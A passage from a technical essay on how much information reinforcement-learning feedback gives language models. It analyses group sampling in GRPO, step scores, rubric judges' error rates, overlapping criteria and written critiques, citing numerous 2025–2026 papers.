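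To see how common unanimous groups are, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, each with a pass rate measured from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column below gives their results, and the last column uses them to calculate how many mixed groups a fixed number of attempts would produce.

| Group size | Unanimous groups | Mixed groups per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 103 |
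| 8 | 44% | 70 |
| 16 | 32% | 43 |
| 32 | 23% | 24 |
| 64 | 17% | 13 |

In larger groups, the attempts are less likely to all pass or all fail, but the same budget covers fewer problems. Larger groups help most on hard problems. In a simplified model with one parameter per problem, Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight attempts produce on average 93% of the update that very large groups would produce when the pass rate is 50%, but only 54% when it is 5%.

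They also conclude that 11.2% of the problems would give unanimous groups at any group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. That figure is probably too high. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, but a much larger group would sometimes contain a success.

*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compares models trained with groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts per problem on easy, medium and hard problems. Larger groups raised average accuracy slightly but consistently at every difficulty level. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries rose with group size after training on hard problems but fell after training on easy ones.

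Unanimous groups are also common in training runs. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that, with eight attempts per group, only about 34% of groups were mixed for a 0.6-billion-parameter model over the first 200 steps, and 44% to 49% for larger models. The smallest model's unanimous groups were mostly all-fail, and larger models had more all-pass groups. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that about 40% of groups were unanimous during training.

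### Filtering groups and choosing problems

The simplest remedy is to discard unanimous groups and sample more problems until the batch is full. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *dynamic sampling*. When they added it to a 32-billion-parameter model's training after several other changes, the AIME 2024 score rose from 42% to 50%. The extra sampling hardly changed total training time, because the model needed fewer steps.

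Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups constant, but the trainer still has to generate the groups it discards. The compute spent on them grows during training as the policy learns to solve more problems reliably. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, dynamic sampling raised the pass rate on hard problems fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

Later tests of dynamic sampling have been less favourable. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored an average of 70.6 with filtering and 71.2 without it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports no gain in accuracy. It attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove all the correct responses to a problem and leave only inferior ones. But DAPO's rule keeps or discards whole groups of responses, so the implementation tested may have differed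 from DAPO's.

Newer methods try to avoid generating unanimous groups in the first place. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey 80 ways of making training cheaper, including these:

| Method | How it works | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| GRESO | Skips problems whose past rewards suggest a unanimous group | Up to 3.35 times fewer attempts |
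| VIGOR | Makes a few trial attempts, then spends more where the rewards vary | 2.3 times fewer attempts on mathematics |
| KGPS | Tracks each pass rate and becomes less certain of it as the policy changes | 83% fewer attempts than dynamic sampling |
| POPO | Replaces unanimous groups with stored groups from earlier in training | About 70% fewer attempts than methods that oversample |

These figures cannot be used to rank the methods. KGPS and POPO look better partly because their baselines generate many attempts and then discard them. Gholipour and colleagues warn that headline speedups cannot be compared across papers because baselines, workloads and model sizes differ.

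Some savings also shrink once we count the compute used for prediction. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, first trained a copy of the model briefly on 512 problems, then measured how the pass rate had changed on every problem in the pool. In the main run, they favoured problems that were moving from near-certain failure towards mixed results. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of mixed groups from 45.8% to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The run matched the best accuracy of ordinary training after 68.5% of its steps. However, the preparation required extra attempts equal to 14.7% of those in the main run, which leaves a net saving of about 17% compared with a full ordinary run.

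Their method considers future pass rates because a problem's current pass rate is a poor guide to whether it will stay useful. In one of their examples, the pass rate rises from 5% to 20% on one problem and from 55% to 92% on another. With groups of eight attempts, the chance of a mixed group rises from 34% to 83% for the first problem and falls from 99% to 49% for the second. The second problem becomes less useful for further training even though its accuracy improves more.

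Trainers can also change the attempts instead of the problems. Zhu and colleagues restarted some attempts partway through earlier ones, which raised the number of mixed groups per batch from 25.9 to 36.7 for their 14-billion-parameter model. *Selective Rollout* describes stopping a group early when its attempts have all settled on the same actions. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) describes sampling a group's responses jointly so that they cover more of the policy's possible outputs, which produced fewer unanimous groups than independent sampling.

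A 50% pass rate maximises the chance of a mixed group, but it may not be the best target for training. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied how much weight the update gave to problems of different difficulty. Concentrating the weight on problems with pass rates between 25% and 40% gave the best chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 tries. *ReNCE* (2026) also reports that keeping only problems the policy failed at least half the time worked better than removing only unanimous groups.

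Selecting problems also changes the training objective. If the trainer samples mid-difficulty problems more often, the policy improves its average score on that selection, which may differ from the original mix. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism of dynamic sampling, which discards most groups from very hard problems. Removing problems permanently is riskier still, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, because the trainer won't detect whether the policy later gets worse at them. Difficulty labels can also be misleading. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that problems labelled "unlearnable" still produced mixed groups 32% of the time.

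### Later epochs and similar problems

The limit of H(S) applies to a whole training run. If a problem has 1,000 equally likely answers, its rewards can deliver at most 9.97 bits about the answer in total, however many times the policy attempts it. Once one attempt has passed, a learner with perfect memory can learn nothing more about the answer. But a policy-gradient step uses only part of the information in each reward, so the policy may benefit from getting the same reward for the same answer again.

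Repeating problems seems to work well in practice. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares runs with the same total amount of training data but different numbers of unique problems, so smaller sets were repeated more often. Performance depended mainly on the number of training steps, not the number of unique problems, although repeating the data 100 times caused overfitting. The repeated attempts may have taught the model which ways of reasoning succeed, and even training on a single problem can improve a model. If the model had mainly been learning the answers, a smaller set should have taught it less.

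Rewards for different problems can also carry overlapping information. Suppose two geometry problems need the same formula, the policy is equally likely to use either of two versions of it, and the rest of its working is always correct. The reward on either problem delivers one bit about which version is right, and the rewards on both together still deliver only one bit.

Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, use similarities between problems to predict pass rates. A training set may contain 100,000 problems and a batch only 256, so hundreds of steps can pass before a problem comes up again. Their model gives problem i a pass rate p_i according to

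$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=z_i\cdot\theta_t-b_i$$

Here θ_t is a list of 32 numbers that estimate the policy's current skills, separate from its weights. z_i describes how much the problem draws on each skill, and b_i is the problem's difficulty. After each batch, the method updates the skill estimates, which changes the predicted pass rates of all related problems, including those the policy has never tried.

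This is only indirect evidence that the rewards themselves are redundant. Duncun and colleagues derive the 32 skills from the text of the problems, and predicting the pass rate well is not the same as predicting the answer. Even if we know that a policy passes half of all geometry problems, a verdict on a new one can still deliver one bit. The overlap reduces the total only when the problems share something the policy has yet to learn, such as the formula in the example.

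## How many bits do step scores and rubrics carry?

Zhang's reply to Thinking Machines implies that a trainer can get past the one-bit limit simply by giving each episode more scores. The trainer can score each step of a solution, each criterion of a rubric, or even each token. If an episode receives T scores and each score has L possible levels, the feedback can take at most L^T different forms, so it can deliver at most T log₂ L bits.

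| Feedback on one episode | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 |
| Seven yes-or-no criteria | 7 |
| Ten steps, each marked right or wrong | 10 |
| Five criteria, each scored from 0 to 3 | 10 |
| Five criteria with six levels each | 12.9 |
| 10,000 tokens, each marked right or wrong | 10,000 |

Real scores fall well short of these ceilings. The proof of the one-bit limit extends to several scores and shows where the bits go:

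$$I(R_{1:T};S\mid\tau)=H(R_{1:T}\mid\tau)-H(R_{1:T}\mid\tau,S)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(R_t\mid\tau)\;\le\;T\log_2 L$$

If some scores help to predict others, the scores' joint entropy H(R₁:T | τ) is smaller than the sum of their separate entropies. The subtracted term is the judge's noise, which is the uncertainty about the scores that remains once the target is known. Trainers then usually combine the scores into one number before they update the policy, which can lose more information.

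Scores also usually carry fewer bits than the last inequality allows, because judges rarely use every level equally often. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several AI judges grade a sample of English learners' essays on a five-level scale. Human raters had put 36.3% of the grades in the top two levels. Four of the AI judges, three language models and a classifier called Jev, each put at most 4.2% there. A judge that uses the top two levels this rarely can deliver at most 1.8 bits per grade, instead of the 2.3 that five levels allow.

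### Marks after the first error

Consider a solution with ten steps. If the steps so far are right, the next one has a 10% chance of containing the first error. Suppose the grader marks every step after the first error as wrong, since it builds on a mistake. Only eleven patterns of marks are then possible: the first error can be at any of the ten steps, or there may be no error. Each mark is uncertain only while the solution is still correct, so the entropy of the whole pattern is

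$$h(0.1)\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^9)=0.469\times 6.51=3.05\text{ bits}$$

The solution is fully correct 35% of the time, so a pass-or-fail reward would carry 0.93 bits. The step marks carry a further 2.12 bits, all about where a failed solution went wrong. If the grader instead judged each step on its own merits, and each step had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the ten marks would carry 4.69 bits.

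When the marks only locate a first error, more detail adds bits slowly. A solution with a hundred steps and a 1% chance of a first error at each has about the same chance of being fully correct, and its hundred marks carry 5.1 bits. Marking all 10,000 tokens of a transcript this way can deliver at most log₂ 10,001, or 13.3 bits. Token marks reach their ceiling only when each token is equally likely to be right or wrong, independently of the others, as with the digits of the secret code. In ordinary prose or algebra, many tokens are almost determined by the ones before.

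### Where step scores come from

People can mark the steps by hand. OpenAI's PRM800K, a data set from 2023, contains about 800,000 such marks on model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. Developers use such data sets to train a *process reward model*, which then marks new transcripts automatically.

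With three possible values each, the 800,000 labels used to train a process reward model contain at most 1.27 million bits. By the data-processing inequality, the model's scores cannot convey more than that from the labels, even if it scores ten million steps in a training run. The scores may also carry information from the model's own pre-training, which can be useful if the policy lacks it. A scorer with exactly the same information as the policy would add nothing new.

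Human marks are expensive, so other methods estimate them from outcomes. Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues described in 2023, takes a partial solution, has a model complete it several times, and compares each final answer with the stored answer. A step gets either a soft score, equal to the fraction of completions that end correctly, or a hard score, which is 1 if at least one completion ends correctly and 0 otherwise.

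The trainer computes these step scores from the completions and their verdicts, so the scores contain no further information about the target. For a problem with a single correct answer, anyone who knows that answer and has read the completions could fill in every score. The extra detail comes from extra attempts. With ten steps and eight completions after each of the first nine, the trainer gets 72 more verdicts, but the model has to write as much text as 36 complete solutions. If those 72 completions contain only five distinct answers, their verdicts give at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, about which answer is correct, because there are only six possible results: one of the five is correct, or none is.

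Such scores may still be easier for a policy gradient to use. Suppose a policy solves a problem 60% of the time when it continues from step four and almost never when it continues from step five. Step five probably contains a mistake, and the scores attach the evidence to that step instead of to the whole solution.

With only eight completions, however, the estimates are rough. If a step lowers the true chance of success from 60% to 40%, the measured drop has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, which is larger than the true 20-point drop. With hard scores, a step that leaves only a 10% chance of success still has a 57% chance of getting a 1, because one successful completion is enough. A sound step can also score 0 if the model is too weak to finish the problem from there.

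### What a judge's errors cost

Suppose half of all responses meet a rubric criterion, and the judge is right 80% of the time whether they do or not. Its verdict delivers

$$1-h(0.8)=1-0.72=0.28\text{ bits}$$

A judge that is wrong one time in five loses nearly three quarters of the information, because the learner cannot tell which verdicts are wrong. At 70% accuracy, each verdict delivers 0.12 bits.

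When most responses meet the criterion, the number of bits also depends on which way the judge errs. Let π be the share of responses that meet it, a the judge's false-accept rate (the share of failing responses that it passes) and b its false-reject rate (the share of satisfactory responses that it fails). The judge says "yes" with probability q = π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a, and its verdict delivers

$$I=h(q)-\pi\,h(b)-(1-\pi)\,h(a)$$

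The judges below are all right 80% of the time on a criterion that 80% of responses meet.

| Judge | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Errs equally often in both directions | 20% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Never accepts a failing response | 0% | 25% | 0.32 |

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends measuring these two error rates for each line of a checklist, using labels known to be correct. It warns against replacing them with a single reliability figure for the whole rubric, or with the judge's agreement with itself when asked again. Self-agreement measures only the randomness in how the model samples its reply, so a judge that accepts everything agrees with itself perfectly.

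Current judges seem to be about as accurate as the one in the first calculation. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on two benchmarks with yes-or-no criteria, one for chemistry answers and one for health advice. Three language models and two classifiers that return only probabilities agreed with the human labels on 70% to 81% of the criteria. If half the criteria were met and errors were equally common in both directions, each verdict would carry 0.12 to 0.30 bits. A rubric of seven such criteria would then deliver at most about two bits out of a possible seven. This estimate treats the human labels as correct, but they contain errors too.

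On HelpSteer2, another of their benchmarks, always giving the same grade matched the human grade 60% of the time, more often than the three language models did (39% to 55%). But only the models' grades carried any information about the human grade.

A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first's. If three judges are each right 80% of the time on a balanced question and err independently, their verdicts together deliver 0.59 bits. If all three always make the same errors, they deliver 0.28 bits, the same as one judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found the judges much closer to the second case. On the graded questions where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A jury's median verdict was never significantly better than the verdicts of its most accurate member.

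Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement about the labels. Where several people had graded the same responses, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on questions on which the raters disagreed. But the pattern also appeared in some cases where the raters were unanimous.

Judges can agree more with each other without giving better feedback. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting rubrics for clarity, without using human labels, made AI judges agree more with each other but not more with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise argues that consensus among language models is not evidence that they agree with humans.

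### Why a 32-bit score does not deliver 32 bits

A finer scale helps only until the steps on it are smaller than the noise. Suppose a score equals the true quality of a response plus random error, and that both follow a normal distribution with standard deviations σ_q and σ_n. The score then delivers

$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

If quality varies five times as much as the error, a score carries 2.35 bits about quality, whether the computer stores the score in 8 binary digits or 32. Most of those digits describe the error. Delivering 32 bits would require errors about four billion times smaller than the differences in quality.

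Even a repeatable score may mostly reflect the judge's opinion. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The grade is the total of five criteria with six levels each, so it has 26 possible values and can carry at most 4.7 bits. Repeated grades from the same judge varied little compared with the differences between essays. By the formula above, with the study's variances, one grade carries about 1.7 bits about the judge's settled opinion of an essay, and the average of three carries about 2.5 bits.

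These averages carried far fewer bits about the human grades. Every judge's average correlated with the human grade at between 0.47 and 0.56. For normally distributed scores with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), which gives 0.18 to 0.27 bits. Averaging repeated grades makes a judge more consistent but does not bring it closer to the human opinion. Human graders also disagree with each other. On four sets of English essays with two trained graders each, the two graders' scores correlated at between 0.62 and 0.77, so one grader's score carried 0.35 to 0.65 bits about the other's.

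The judges also differed greatly in harshness, with the harshest giving 219 points less on average than the most lenient. The mean grade over a hundred essays would therefore carry roughly two bits about the severity of the judge who gave the grades, which has nothing to do with the quality of the essays.

This kind of bias may do no harm in training. If one judge grades a whole group and takes 189 points off every response, the group average also falls by 189, and the advantages do not change. But the same bias can destroy information if the trainer converts the grade to a pass or fail. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays in the sample passed by the human grade but failed by one harsh judge's grade.

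Biases that vary from response to response are worse, because subtracting the average does not remove them. In the Portuguese study, disagreements about particular essays made up 14% of all variation in the grades, nearly twice the share that came from repeating a judgement. A judge might also approve every response longer than 500 words and reject the rest. If half the responses are that long and length is unrelated to correctness, each verdict has one bit of entropy but carries no information about correctness. A policy trained on these verdicts can still learn that the judge favours long responses.

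### Counting overlapping criteria

A rubric may have one criterion for whether a report's figures are accurate and another for whether its calculations are correct. A response that fails one will often fail the other, so the second verdict adds less information than it would alone. Researchers sometimes express this overlap as an *effective number of criteria*, the number of independent criteria that would be equivalent to the actual set. There are several ways to calculate it, and they measure different things.

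*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses one to measure how well a rubric averages out noise. With independent errors of equal size and criterion weights w_j, the effective number is

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Ten equally weighted criteria have an effective number of ten. If one criterion has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective number falls to 3.3, because the error on that criterion dominates the total error.

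This formula is too generous when the errors are correlated. For M equally weighted criteria whose errors have a pairwise correlation of c, the effective number of independent criteria is M/(1 + (M − 1)c). At a correlation of 0.3, ten criteria are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise this above 3.3. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) derives an upper limit on how often a rubric's combined verdict will favour the wrong response. This limit rises as the criteria become more correlated, so the paper recommends removing criteria that repeat one another.

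Estimating how much criteria overlap requires scores on each criterion for many responses. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had experts score 210 AI-written consulting reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria. An outside expert had helped design the criteria not to overlap, but the pairwise correlations between scores still ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged 0.60. The correlation was highest between data integrity and precision of execution.

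The *participation ratio* is a common summary of such a table. It divides the square of the number of criteria by the sum of all the squared correlations, including each criterion's correlation of 1 with itself. The ratio is 25/5 = 5 for five unrelated criteria and 25/25 = 1 for five identical ones. For the consulting rubric, it is 25/12.3, or about 2.0. Asthana and colleagues inferred that the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities.

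Correlation alone lowers the rubric's ceiling only from 10 bits to about 8. For normally distributed scores, the overlap in bits is −½ log₂ det C, where det C is the determinant of the correlation matrix. This comes to about 2 bits for this rubric. Counting the rubric as two criteria would give a ceiling of 4 bits, which is too low because criteria with a correlation of 0.6 still vary a good deal independently of each other. The participation ratio gives little weight to this independent variation, which entropy counts in full.

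Correlations between criteria cannot show whether the part of each mark that is independent of the others is information or noise. Suppose the target is a single overall quality, each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.6, and everything the criteria do not share is noise. One criterion would then deliver 0.66 bits about that quality, five would deliver 1.54, and ten 2.0. The same marks on five criteria could therefore deliver about 1.5 bits or close to 8, depending on the target and on how much of the disagreement between criteria is information rather than noise.

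In the consulting reports, individual criteria seem to carry at least some information of their own. Among reports that passed at least 80% of a separate set of automatic checks, 12 scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, so dropping that criterion would have hidden a weakness. But part of the overlap between criteria may come from the graders. One expert scored all five criteria for a given report, and a good overall impression can raise every score, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. Sunkavalli tested a remedy with six inexpensive judges, asking for each criterion in a separate request. This cut the median correlation between criteria, after accounting for essay quality, from 0.31 to 0.16.

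Judges can also be reliable on one criterion and unreliable on another. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tested several models on summaries and conversations, and none was acceptably consistent on every criterion. For the conversations, reliability ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 on naturalness, coherence and engagement, but was lower on whether the reply was understandable. A count of criteria, even an effective count, gives reliable and unreliable verdicts equal weight.

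Yazdani and colleagues use a model from educational testing that handles overlap and reliability together. It assumes that each response has one underlying quality q, and that the response meets criterion j with probability

$$P_j(q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(q-b_j)}}$$

The difficulty b_j is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a_j is large if good responses meet the criterion much more often than slightly worse ones. A verdict is most informative when the difficulty is close to the quality of the response, for the same reason that pass-or-fail rewards are most informative at a pass rate of 50%. The criterion "Answers in English" gives almost no information about a strong model, because nearly all of its responses meet it.

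The researchers used this model to choose which criteria to check and to turn the verdicts into a reward. Averaged over four data sets, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with only half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. This suggests that the criteria overlap a good deal. But the same scoring method beat GRPO by 1.7 points when it used the full rubric, so the other half of the criteria still seems to have helped.

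### Adding the marks together

Ten independent criteria, each met by half the responses, carry 10 bits if the judge is always right. If the trainer keeps only the number of criteria met, 2.7 bits remain, because different combinations of criteria can give the same total. For example, there are 252 ways to meet five criteria out of ten.

Trainers often use a preference label, which records only which of two responses is better and so loses even more information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a trainer who has the criterion marks for both responses can work out which one the rubric favours, but can't recover the marks from that preference. In the ten-criterion example, twenty marks become a single label that carries at most one bit, or log₂ 3 bits if ties are possible.

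GRPO may discard information again when it converts the totals to advantages. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, so each response scores 0, 1 or 2. Ignoring order, the two scores can combine in six ways. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the only remaining distinction is whether the scores were equal or one response was ahead. A response that is better on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that is better on a single reward. The paper's method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which distinguishes a lead on both from a lead on one. In this example, skipping the division by the standard deviation would also keep that distinction.

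*GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can get a negative advantage when the reward combines different kinds of score. Suppose a correct answer, good formatting and brevity earn one point each. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long scores 1, and a short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2. In a group of these two, the average is 1.5, so the update makes the correct response less likely.

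In principle, a single number could preserve every mark. If the ten criteria had weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, each of the 1,024 patterns would give a different total, and the reward would carry all 10 bits. This would help a policy gradient little, because the training rule doesn't decode the total into separate criteria. The update would still push the whole response up or down, only by a different amount.

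### One advantage per episode or one per step

Yingru Li makes the way rewards enter the update central in the essay *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning*. Qi Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, summarises the argument and uses it to explain why small adapters suffice for reinforcement learning. Li contrasts two forms of the policy gradient. The first gives the whole episode a single advantage A, as GRPO does. The second gives a separate advantage A_t to each action a_t that the policy takes in a situation s_t. For a language model, an action is usually one token, or a step if the trainer groups tokens together. The second update is

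$$g=\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

According to Qi Lu's summary, the first form can carry at most log₂ B bits per episode, where B is the batch size. The second can carry up to H(r), the entropy of the sequence of rewards. Li calls the first limit structural, because neither a larger model nor more computation can raise it.

The distinction is sound, but log₂ B is an odd limit. It presumably comes from the fact that B episodes have at most B different advantages, but a batch may not contain every value the advantage could have taken. With a batch of one, the formula gives zero bits. That is correct if the baseline is the batch's own average, since the advantage is then always zero, but a pass-or-fail reward with a baseline fixed in advance can still deliver a full bit. With pass-or-fail rewards, the limit is one bit per episode however large the batch. A safer rule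 is that the first form carries at most the entropy of the single number A.

In the ten-step solution, how the update uses the bits matters as well as how many there are. Suppose the first error is at step seven, so the first six steps are marked right and the last four wrong. Because every step after the first error is marked wrong, the total of 6 is enough to locate the error, and adding up the marks loses none of the 3.05 bits. But if other attempts in the group did better, an update with one advantage for the whole solution discourages all ten steps, including the six good ones. With a separate advantage for each step, based on that step's own mark, the update can use the same bits to reinforce the first six steps and discourage the seventh.

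If each step can be right or wrong independently of the others, adding up the marks loses information. For ten steps with a 10% chance of error at each, the separate marks carry 4.69 bits and their total carries 1.84. Separate marks can therefore deliver more bits than the total and also direct them to the right steps.

Computing a separate advantage for each step adds no information if the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. A common rule credits each step with all later rewards, so with a single final reward every step gets the same credit. Some methods train a second network, a *critic*, to predict the final reward from each partial transcript, and use the change in its prediction at each step as that step's advantage. The advantages then differ from step to step, but the critic was trained on earlier rewards and takes only the transcript as input, so the current episode still contributes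 at most one bit about the target.

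## How many bits does a written critique carry?

A total score doesn't show which step or criterion failed, but a written critique can, and it can also explain the mistake and suggest a correction. At three bits per token, Ord's estimate for most of pre-training, a 200-token critique has 600 bits of entropy. It usually delivers far fewer bits, because most of that entropy comes from the critic's choice of words.

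With S for the target and τ for the transcript, as before, the information that a critique F delivers is

$$I(F;S\mid\tau)=H(F\mid\tau)-H(F\mid\tau,S)$$

The first term on the right is the 600 bits. The second covers the phrasing, the order of the points and the critic's mistakes. The learner's initial uncertainty is still the upper limit, so even a critique of several pages can deliver at most 9.97 bits about the answer to an AIME problem.

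*Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares three types of critique. The shortest states only that the solution is incorrect, which carries at most one bit. The second also gives the correct answer, such as 7/25, so a few extra tokens may supply all the remaining information about the answer. The longest is a model's step-by-step assessment, ending with a verdict of right or wrong. It may carry little more information about the answer than the shortest does, but much more about how to solve such problems than the second.

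The number of bits also depends on what the learner already believes. Suppose a solution has ten steps and exactly one is wrong. A reliable critic who names step three delivers 3.3 bits to a learner that suspected all ten steps equally, and 0.15 bits to one that was already 90% sure the error was there. *REV* (2022) notes that language models often write explanations that only restate the answer, and it measures the information an explanation adds beyond that restatement.

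In open-ended tasks, the target may be a set of requirements instead of an answer. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) treats critiques as evidence about which hidden requirements a response violates. If a response violates exactly one of 20 equally likely requirements, a critique that identifies it delivers 4.3 bits.

### A hidden solution with five steps

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* presents a theory of how much faster an agent can learn when feedback is richer. In this theory, each of the agent's attempts has a reward, but the agent never sees it and receives only text.

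A *hypothesis* is a description of the task that determines the score and feedback every attempt would receive. In the game Battleship, it could be a layout of the hidden ships. A *hypothesis verifier* compares a hypothesis with the feedback on one attempt, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 otherwise. It can show that a hypothesis is false but not that it is true, just as a program can pass a unit test and still have bugs.

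In the paper's example, the agent has one of three possible coins, whose chances of heads are 0, 0.1 and 0.5. If the agent bets on heads, the reply "match" rules out the first coin, while "miss" rules out none. If the three coins are equally likely at the start, the reply carries 0.23 bits about which coin it is. This simple verifier uses only some of that information, because it ignores that "match" is five times as likely with the third coin as with the second.

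The theory also requires the feedback to be *unbiased*, meaning that on average no false hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one. Individual replies can still mislead the agent.

The paper measures the difficulty of a task by adapting the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) compares it, as they did, to the number of questions a politician can answer without revealing a position. For an agent that sees rewards, the eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which the earlier rewards never determine the next one. The *transfer eluder dimension*, which uses feedback instead of rewards, is the length of the longest sequence in which, before each attempt, two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but imply different scores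 for that attempt. The full definition allows for small errors. If the feedback distinguishes hypotheses at least as well as the reward would, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary one.

The paper's main example is a hidden solution with L steps and n options per step, where only one sequence is right. With five steps and ten options per step, there are 100,000 possible solutions. The table gives the paper's results for the dimension, followed by the bits delivered by the reply to a blind first guess. The last column is the average number of attempts, including the correct one, for a learner that remembers every reply.

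| Feedback on an attempt | Dimension grows like | With L = 5 and n = 10 | Bits from the first reply | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | n^L | 100,000 | 0.00018 | 50,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | nL | 50 | 0.52 | 23.5 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 3.69 | 5.5 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 | 16.6 | 2 |

The number of bits in each reply largely explains the gaps. The learner starts with 16.6 bits of uncertainty, as with a guess among 100,000 tokens, and a pass or fail delivers only 0.00018 bits. The first error is at step one 90% of the time, so learning its position delivers only 0.52 bits on average. A correction gives the right answer for the first wrong step and confirms any steps before it, which delivers 3.69 bits on average. Dividing 16.6 by these amounts gives about 92,000, 32 and 4.5, and a reply that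 delivers all 16.6 bits gives 1. These figures are close to the dimension in each row, but they don't match exactly because the information per reply changes as the learner narrows down the options, and because the dimension describes the worst case.

Going from the first row to the second adds only half a bit per attempt but saves nearly 50,000 attempts, because knowing where the first error is turns one search through 100,000 solutions into five searches through ten options each.

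### Where real critiques differ

The table assumes that each step has one right option and that a critic can check the steps in order. Real problems often have several valid solutions. A step may be correct but not lead to a solution, and a correction from one proof may not fit the rest of another.

It also assumes that the critic is always right. Suppose a critic corrects a step with ten equally likely options, names the right one 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The correction then delivers 2.0 bits instead of 3.3.

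Random errors like these only slow the learner down, since the right option still comes up most often over many critiques. Systematic errors are more harmful. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* extends its guarantee to cases where the true hypothesis has an average penalty of up to Δ above the minimum. The bound on the agent's total shortfall then gains a term of order √Δ per attempt, which more feedback from the same critic does not remove. Consulting several critics may not help much either, because language models often make the same errors as each other, as Rao and Callison-Burch found for rubric judges.

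The learner must also be able to consider the true hypothesis, predict how an attempt would score under it, and tell whether a critique contradicts it. The researchers partly tested this by reading ten games of Battleship played by a language model. The model's proposed hypotheses included the true one in about 96% of the steps. But Battleship is a favourable case, because the board is small and a program gives accurate replies. A model that lacks a mathematical concept may never propose the right hypothesis. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also reports that models fail to make full use of external feedback, even when the critic has access to the correct answer.

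Finally, the transfer eluder dimension does not set a minimum number of attempts. Suppose a critic always states the best response, but the rewards for other responses are arbitrary. The dimension is infinite because the learner never finds out what the other responses would have scored, yet the learner can give the best response on its second attempt. The researchers note that nobody can estimate the dimension directly for a language model. They suggest looking for a measure of how much information feedback provides about the best action, which would be mutual information with the best action as the target.

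### Estimating the bits with a language model

Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probability of every possible critique for every possible target. A language model offers a cheaper estimate because it can assign a probability to a known correct answer y, first without the critique and then with it:

$$\text{gain}=\log_2 p(y\mid x,\tau,F)-\log_2 p(y\mid x,\tau)$$

*LLM Microscope* (2025) defines a score of this kind, the *contextual log-likelihood gain*, to measure how much a piece of context helps a model give the correct answer.

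Suppose a model has failed a problem and gives the correct answer a probability of 2%. If a critique raises this to 32%, the gain is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A misleading critique that lowers it to 0.5% has a gain of −2 bits. If the model's probabilities were accurate both with and without critiques, the average gain over many problems would equal the mutual information between the critique and the answer. In practice they aren't, and the method has several biases.

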